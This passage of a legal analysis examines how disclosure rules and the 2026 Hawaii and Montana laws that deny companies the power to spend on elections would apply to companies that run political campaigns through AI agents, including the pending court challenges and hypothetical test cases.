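When a company delegates a campaign to an AI agent, requiring the ads to name the company is both the safest rule in court and the most useful to readers. Courts have long upheld disclaimer requirements for election advertising, and "Paid for by Jones Trucking" lets a voter see why someone is attacking Representative Smith over a haulage bill. A "Made with AI" label wouldn't show whether the ad came from a hospital, a rival candidate or a teenager. Applying the requirement only above a spending threshold would exempt individuals like McIntyre.

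A bot disclosure is worth adding where the agent deals with people directly. A voter who starts arguing with a text message should know that no one at the other end can be persuaded. A law could require companies' agents to say that they are bots at the start of private conversations and whenever someone asks. *Riley*'s footnote and the telephone cases would support such a law, and a notice as short as "Automated message from Jones Trucking" would avoid the burden that the Court objected to in the *NIFLA* notices. Extending the requirement to everyone's public posts would be much riskier legally, because it would raise the anonymity problem and because public posts don't intrude on the reader.

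AI label requirements are hardest to defend in court when they depend on whether a message deceives voters or hurts a candidate. A neutral label for all AI-made political content might fare better, but as more advertisers use AI to draft or edit, the label would appear on almost everything and readers would learn very little from it.

A label that names the company would not tell a voter whether it runs 300 other accounts that tell different voters different things. A legislature could require companies above the spending threshold to publish a list of their automated accounts and an archive of those accounts' posts, which an agent could produce from its own log. The duty should fall on the company rather than on the sites that carry its posts, because a federal appeals court in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) blocked Maryland from making news sites publish records about the political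 advertisements they carried. An archive would be more burdensome than a one-line notice and therefore easier to challenge, but it would let journalists and opponents see the whole campaign and answer it.

If a company has no human managers, the disclaimer might name an obscure LLC with no owner to look up. The bot disclosure would then be more informative, especially if it had to state that no person directs the company's political activity.

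## State laws that deny companies the power to spend on elections

Disclosure rules let a company campaign through an AI agent as long as readers can find out who is paying. In 2026, Hawaii and Montana adopted laws meant to stop companies from spending on elections at all, whether a person or an agent places the advertisements. Supporters say the laws don't restrict anyone's speech, because they only change a company's legal powers.

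### Rights and powers

A constitutional right limits what government may do to its holder. *Citizens United*, for example, bars government from restricting companies' independent political spending. A corporate power is a legal capacity that a company has only because a state statute grants it, such as the capacity to own land, sign contracts or appear in court. Human beings have these capacities without such a statute.

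Lawyers call an act outside a company's powers *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". In the nineteenth century a legislature might charter a company to build a particular railway, and a judge could refuse to enforce the company's contract to do something else. The doctrine lost most of its importance as states gave companies nearly every power they might want. Hawaii's current statute gives a corporation "the same powers as an individual" to carry on its business.

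Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress has revived the idea as a way around *Citizens United*. His theory has four steps:

1. States create companies. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "the mere creature of law", with only the properties its charter confers.
2. States may change the powers they grant. *Dartmouth* stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a college's charter, but Justice Joseph Story suggested that legislatures could reserve the power to amend future charters, and states did so.
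3. The Constitution does not require a state to give companies the power to spend on elections.
4. A company without that power has nothing for the First Amendment to protect, so a state that withholds it violates no right.

Lawyers largely agree that states create companies and may change their powers, but they dispute whether a state can use that authority to remove an activity the First Amendment protects. *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) quotes Moore's answer that the Supreme Court said "nowhere in any case" that a state must give companies the capacity to spend in politics. Moore is right that the Court has never decided the question in those terms.

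### Hawaii's Act 11 and Montana's Initiative 194

Hawaii Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on May 14, 2026. Only one member of the state House had voted against it, according to Ballotpedia. Montana voters approved Initiative 194 on November 3 by 65 percent to 34. Both laws deny companies the power to pay or contribute "money or anything of value" to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee or a ballot question officially before the voters. The table compares the laws' other terms, as given in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) and the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

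| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who loses the power | Corporations, LLCs, limited partnerships, credit unions, nonprofits and similar bodies | Any entity that owes its "existence, legal status, or limited liability shield" to Montana law |
| Out-of-state companies | Covered if they do business, hold property or pay for election activity in Hawaii | Covered on the same terms in Montana |
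| News exemption | "Bona fide" news, commentary and editorials in a broadcast or periodical, including blogs | "Bona fide news, commentary, or editorial content" |
| Other exemptions | Committees that exist solely for politics | Political committees, and people acting for themselves |
| Penalties | Range from extra reporting and loss of state contracts to dissolution | Loss of limited liability and other privileges of incorporation |

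Neither news exemption applies to an outlet that a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls. A Montana company that loses its privileges can regain them only if it gives up a sum equal to everything it spent, certifies that it will comply in future and meets any further conditions the state sets.

Montana's initiative covers federal and state races. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) describes Hawaii's law as covering state elections and ballot initiatives.

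### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued on June 5, 2026. It argues that Act 11 violates the First Amendment and will do more harm to small local organisations than to the large corporate spenders legislators had in mind, according to Aloha State Daily's *Lawsuit filed against Act 11* (2026). Its lawyers at the Institute for Free Speech add that the law would silence unions, charities and advocacy groups. The U.S. Chamber filed its own suit on September 24. The opposition crosses party lines, and the American Civil Liberties Union has sided with the challengers. In *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight*, Silvert (2026) announces that he is leaving the organisation for that reason.

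Hawaii's legislators defended the Act in its own text, finding that creating a company is "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right", and that the Act leaves every human being as free as before to speak, petition and associate. In *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii's innovative solution*, a brief supporting the state, the watchdog group CREW argues that the safeguards the Supreme Court expected to check corporate spending have failed.

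Judge Leslie Kobayashi is hearing both Hawaii cases. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page by a group that supports the Act, reports that on October 13 she heard the Grassroot Institute's request to suspend the law and the state's request to dismiss the suit. She then cancelled a hearing in the Chamber's case and will decide based on the written arguments. As of November 13 she had not ruled on whether to block the Act, though the court had rejected a supporting brief from the Act's sponsor and other lawmakers. Attorney General Anne Lopez leaves office on December 7. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask her nominated successor, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands.

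In Montana, the challengers filed suit 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They include the Frontier Institute, a think tank, and the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation but says it relies on corporate money for its independent spending. In their complaint, the challengers cite *Citizens United* 11 times, call the initiative "a ban on an organization's speech", and object that vague terms leave groups unsure what they may do.

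Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is one of the defendants, but he agrees with the challengers that the initiative infringes free speech and will not defend it, according to *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality* (O'Neil, 2026). *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the group that sponsored the initiative has asked to defend it instead. When that article appeared on November 20, there were no reports of a court blocking the law.

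*Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (Winger, 2026) names William Mercer as the judge, but *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money* (O'Brien, 2026), published two weeks later, names Brian Morris. Morris was on the Montana Supreme Court in 2011 when it upheld the state's 1912 ban on corporate election spending despite *Citizens United*. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 the next year in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock*, without hearing oral argument.

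### Objections and replies

*Citizens United* and *Bullock* are the most direct obstacles to these laws. The state punishes a company for the same act, buying a political advertisement, whether a statute forbids the purchase or declares that the company has no power to make it. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes the Hawaii law as reclassifying political speech as a "power" that the state can revoke. The theory behind these laws also resembles Justice Rehnquist's dissent in *Bellotti*, which no other justice joined.

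Defenders reply that Montana's 1912 law prohibited companies from using a power they had, while the new laws withhold the power itself. That difference matters in contract law, but it is hard to see why it should under the First Amendment. The companies keep the power to advertise on almost every other subject. If a state may withhold powers subject by subject, it could also withhold the power to publish criticism of the governor. Defenders who say this would be unconstitutional concede that the First Amendment limits how a state defines corporate powers.

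Another objection rests on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not require recipients to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make charities adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS. Justice Kennedy applied similar reasoning to companies in *Citizens United*, writing that a state cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return for the advantages of incorporation.

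Moore's theory would avoid this objection, because a company gives up nothing if it never had the power. But the laws' wording undermines that defence. Montana's text calls the absence of political spending power "a condition of state-conferred legal status and charter privileges". Hawaii's Act provides that if a ruling would restore political spending power to some class of companies, the grant of powers to that class has no effect. Read literally, the Act could take away the power to own property or sign contracts from companies that won in court.

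Hawaii's legislators compared their Act to the federal rule that tax-exempt charities may not campaign, which courts have upheld. The comparison helps the state less than it first appears to. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted a similar limit on charities' lobbying because Congress need not subsidise lobbying, but a charity could still lobby through an affiliate that did not take tax-deductible gifts. A company in Hawaii or Montana could not fund such an affiliate or give to a political committee, so its owners would have to campaign with their own money.

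The theory is weakest for out-of-state companies. A Delaware corporation gets its powers from Delaware, so Montana is not withholding a power it granted. Both laws deal with this by treating an outside company as doing business in the state if it "directly or indirectly undertakes, finances, or directs" political spending there, so buying one advertisement would be enough.

Defenders of these laws can point out that states have long set terms for outside companies. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require companies that register there to accept lawsuits in its courts over events elsewhere. But in *Terral v. Burke Construction* (1922), it held that Arkansas could not revoke a Missouri company's licence to do business there for having used the federal courts. *Terral* is the closer precedent, because Arkansas was punishing a company for exercising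 a constitutional right.

Hawaii's entire Act falls if a final judgment limits its out-of-state rule in any respect. This keeps mainland companies from being free to campaign in Hawaii when local ones are not. Montana's initiative has no such clause, so a partial defeat there could leave out-of-state companies free to campaign while Montana companies could not. Montana also faces a separate problem in congressional races, because federal campaign finance law overrides state laws on federal elections.

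Under current precedent, the challengers will probably win in the lower courts. The Supreme Court could accept Moore's theory, but a majority that struck down limits on party spending in *NRSC* is unlikely to.

### The test cases under Montana's text

If the initiative survived, a manager's approval of each text in *reviewed drafting* would make no difference, because the only test under the initiative is whether the company spent something of value on an election.

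In the *delegated campaign*, spending from the $5 million would be unlawful from the first advertisement against a candidate. The initiative applies to an act "by an artificial person" and does not mention employees, knowledge or intent. A court would probably treat the agent's purchases as the company's because the company owns the account and supplies the money, especially if the court regarded the agent as an instrument. Lack of authorisation for a particular purchase would be a weak defence, because the penalties apply to spending that no one at the company has the power to authorise.

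Suppose a Montana trucking firm tells its agent to find customers, and the agent pays $50 to sponsor a post praising a candidate who wants better roads. Under the initiative, the firm would forfeit its privileges "as a matter of law", and its shareholders could become personally liable for its debts. The initiative requires notice and a hearing, and a judge might look for a way to spare the firm, but the text has no exception for small sums or honest mistakes. A careful company would block political payments in its agent's payment software instead of relying on instructions.

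The television station that sold airtime to such an agent would also be worse off, because it might never be paid. The initiative makes the purchase void even if the agent had apparent authority, and neither reliance nor later approval can cure it. Stations would therefore have a reason to ask who is behind an agent's order.

Montana's rule would probably cover unpaid social media posts, which are exempt from the federal disclaimer rule, because Montana's definition does not depend on paying a platform. A company that pays a computing provider to generate 200,000 attacks on a candidate has spent money to oppose that candidate. The words "anything of value" extend the rule to a company that runs the agent on computers it already owns, since processing time has a market price. Taken literally, those words might also cover a manager who uses the company's chatbot subscription to write one post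 for a candidate. A court or the secretary of state would need to set a minimum.

The trucking firm would have a better chance with a news site. As under the federal press exemption, a site that the firm owned and its agent wrote could qualify. Montana's exemption is also broader than Hawaii's, which requires a broadcaster or a periodical of some kind. Montana exempts the "distribution" of content, so the firm could argue that each of its agent's posts is commentary. If that argument succeeded, the rule against unpaid posts would cover very little. Courts would have to prevent this by treating the words "bona fide" as a limit on the exemption, probably by asking whether the site covers anything besides the campaign.

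The exemption for political committees might be just as useful to companies. Montana's election law treats a business that makes an election expenditure as an "incidental" political committee, and the initiative does not include its own definition of "political committee." A court would probably reject a reading that exempted almost every company the voters meant to cover. Hawaii's drafters avoided the problem by exempting only committees that exist solely for political purposes.

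In principle, the initiative suits a company with no human managers unusually well. State law creates an LLC even if software runs it, so nobody has to decide whether the LLC has views or whether a person is speaking. The initiative would void any clause in the operating agreement that lets the software spend on elections. The main penalty, loss of limited liability, would have little effect on an LLC without members because no one would lose that protection. The attorney general would have to ask a court to freeze the LLC's political spending or take the money. Hawaii's power to dissolve the entity would be more effective.

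Software can also hold money outside any legal entity, for example if someone gives an agent the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet and leaves it to buy advertising. The agent is not an artificial person under the initiative, because Montana gives it no legal status. If several people controlled the wallet together, a court might treat them as a partnership or an association. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the holders of voting tokens in Ooki DAO, an online trading organisation, formed an association that regulators could sue. Montana's official ballot summary lists unincorporated associations among artificial persons, but the definition in the law does not name them. If one person funded the wallet alone, the initiative would not apply, since it exempts people acting for themselves. A company that funded the wallet from its own account would still be spending its own money.

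### Lobbying and wealthy individuals

The *lobbying agent* could continue almost unchanged. Letters to legislators about a bill and comments on a regulation do not support or oppose a candidate or a ballot question, so neither state's law covers them. The agent could also campaign for or against a proposed ballot measure until officials certified it. A company that could no longer threaten legislators with election advertising might spend the money on letters instead, and the public would see less of its activity.

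Individuals could still use agents in elections. The owner of the trucking firm could pay himself a $5 million dividend, rent the same agent and run the same campaign, and *Buckley* would protect his spending. He could also give the money to a super PAC that uses agents. Defenders accept this because they want to keep corporate treasuries out of elections without limiting individuals' rights. The owner would at least have to pay tax on the dividend and spend his own money, which protects other shareholders who disagree with him. But a thousand drivers who each gave $50 to an incorporated association could not use that association to answer him. They would have to form a political committee, register it and file reports, while he could use the agent without forming one.
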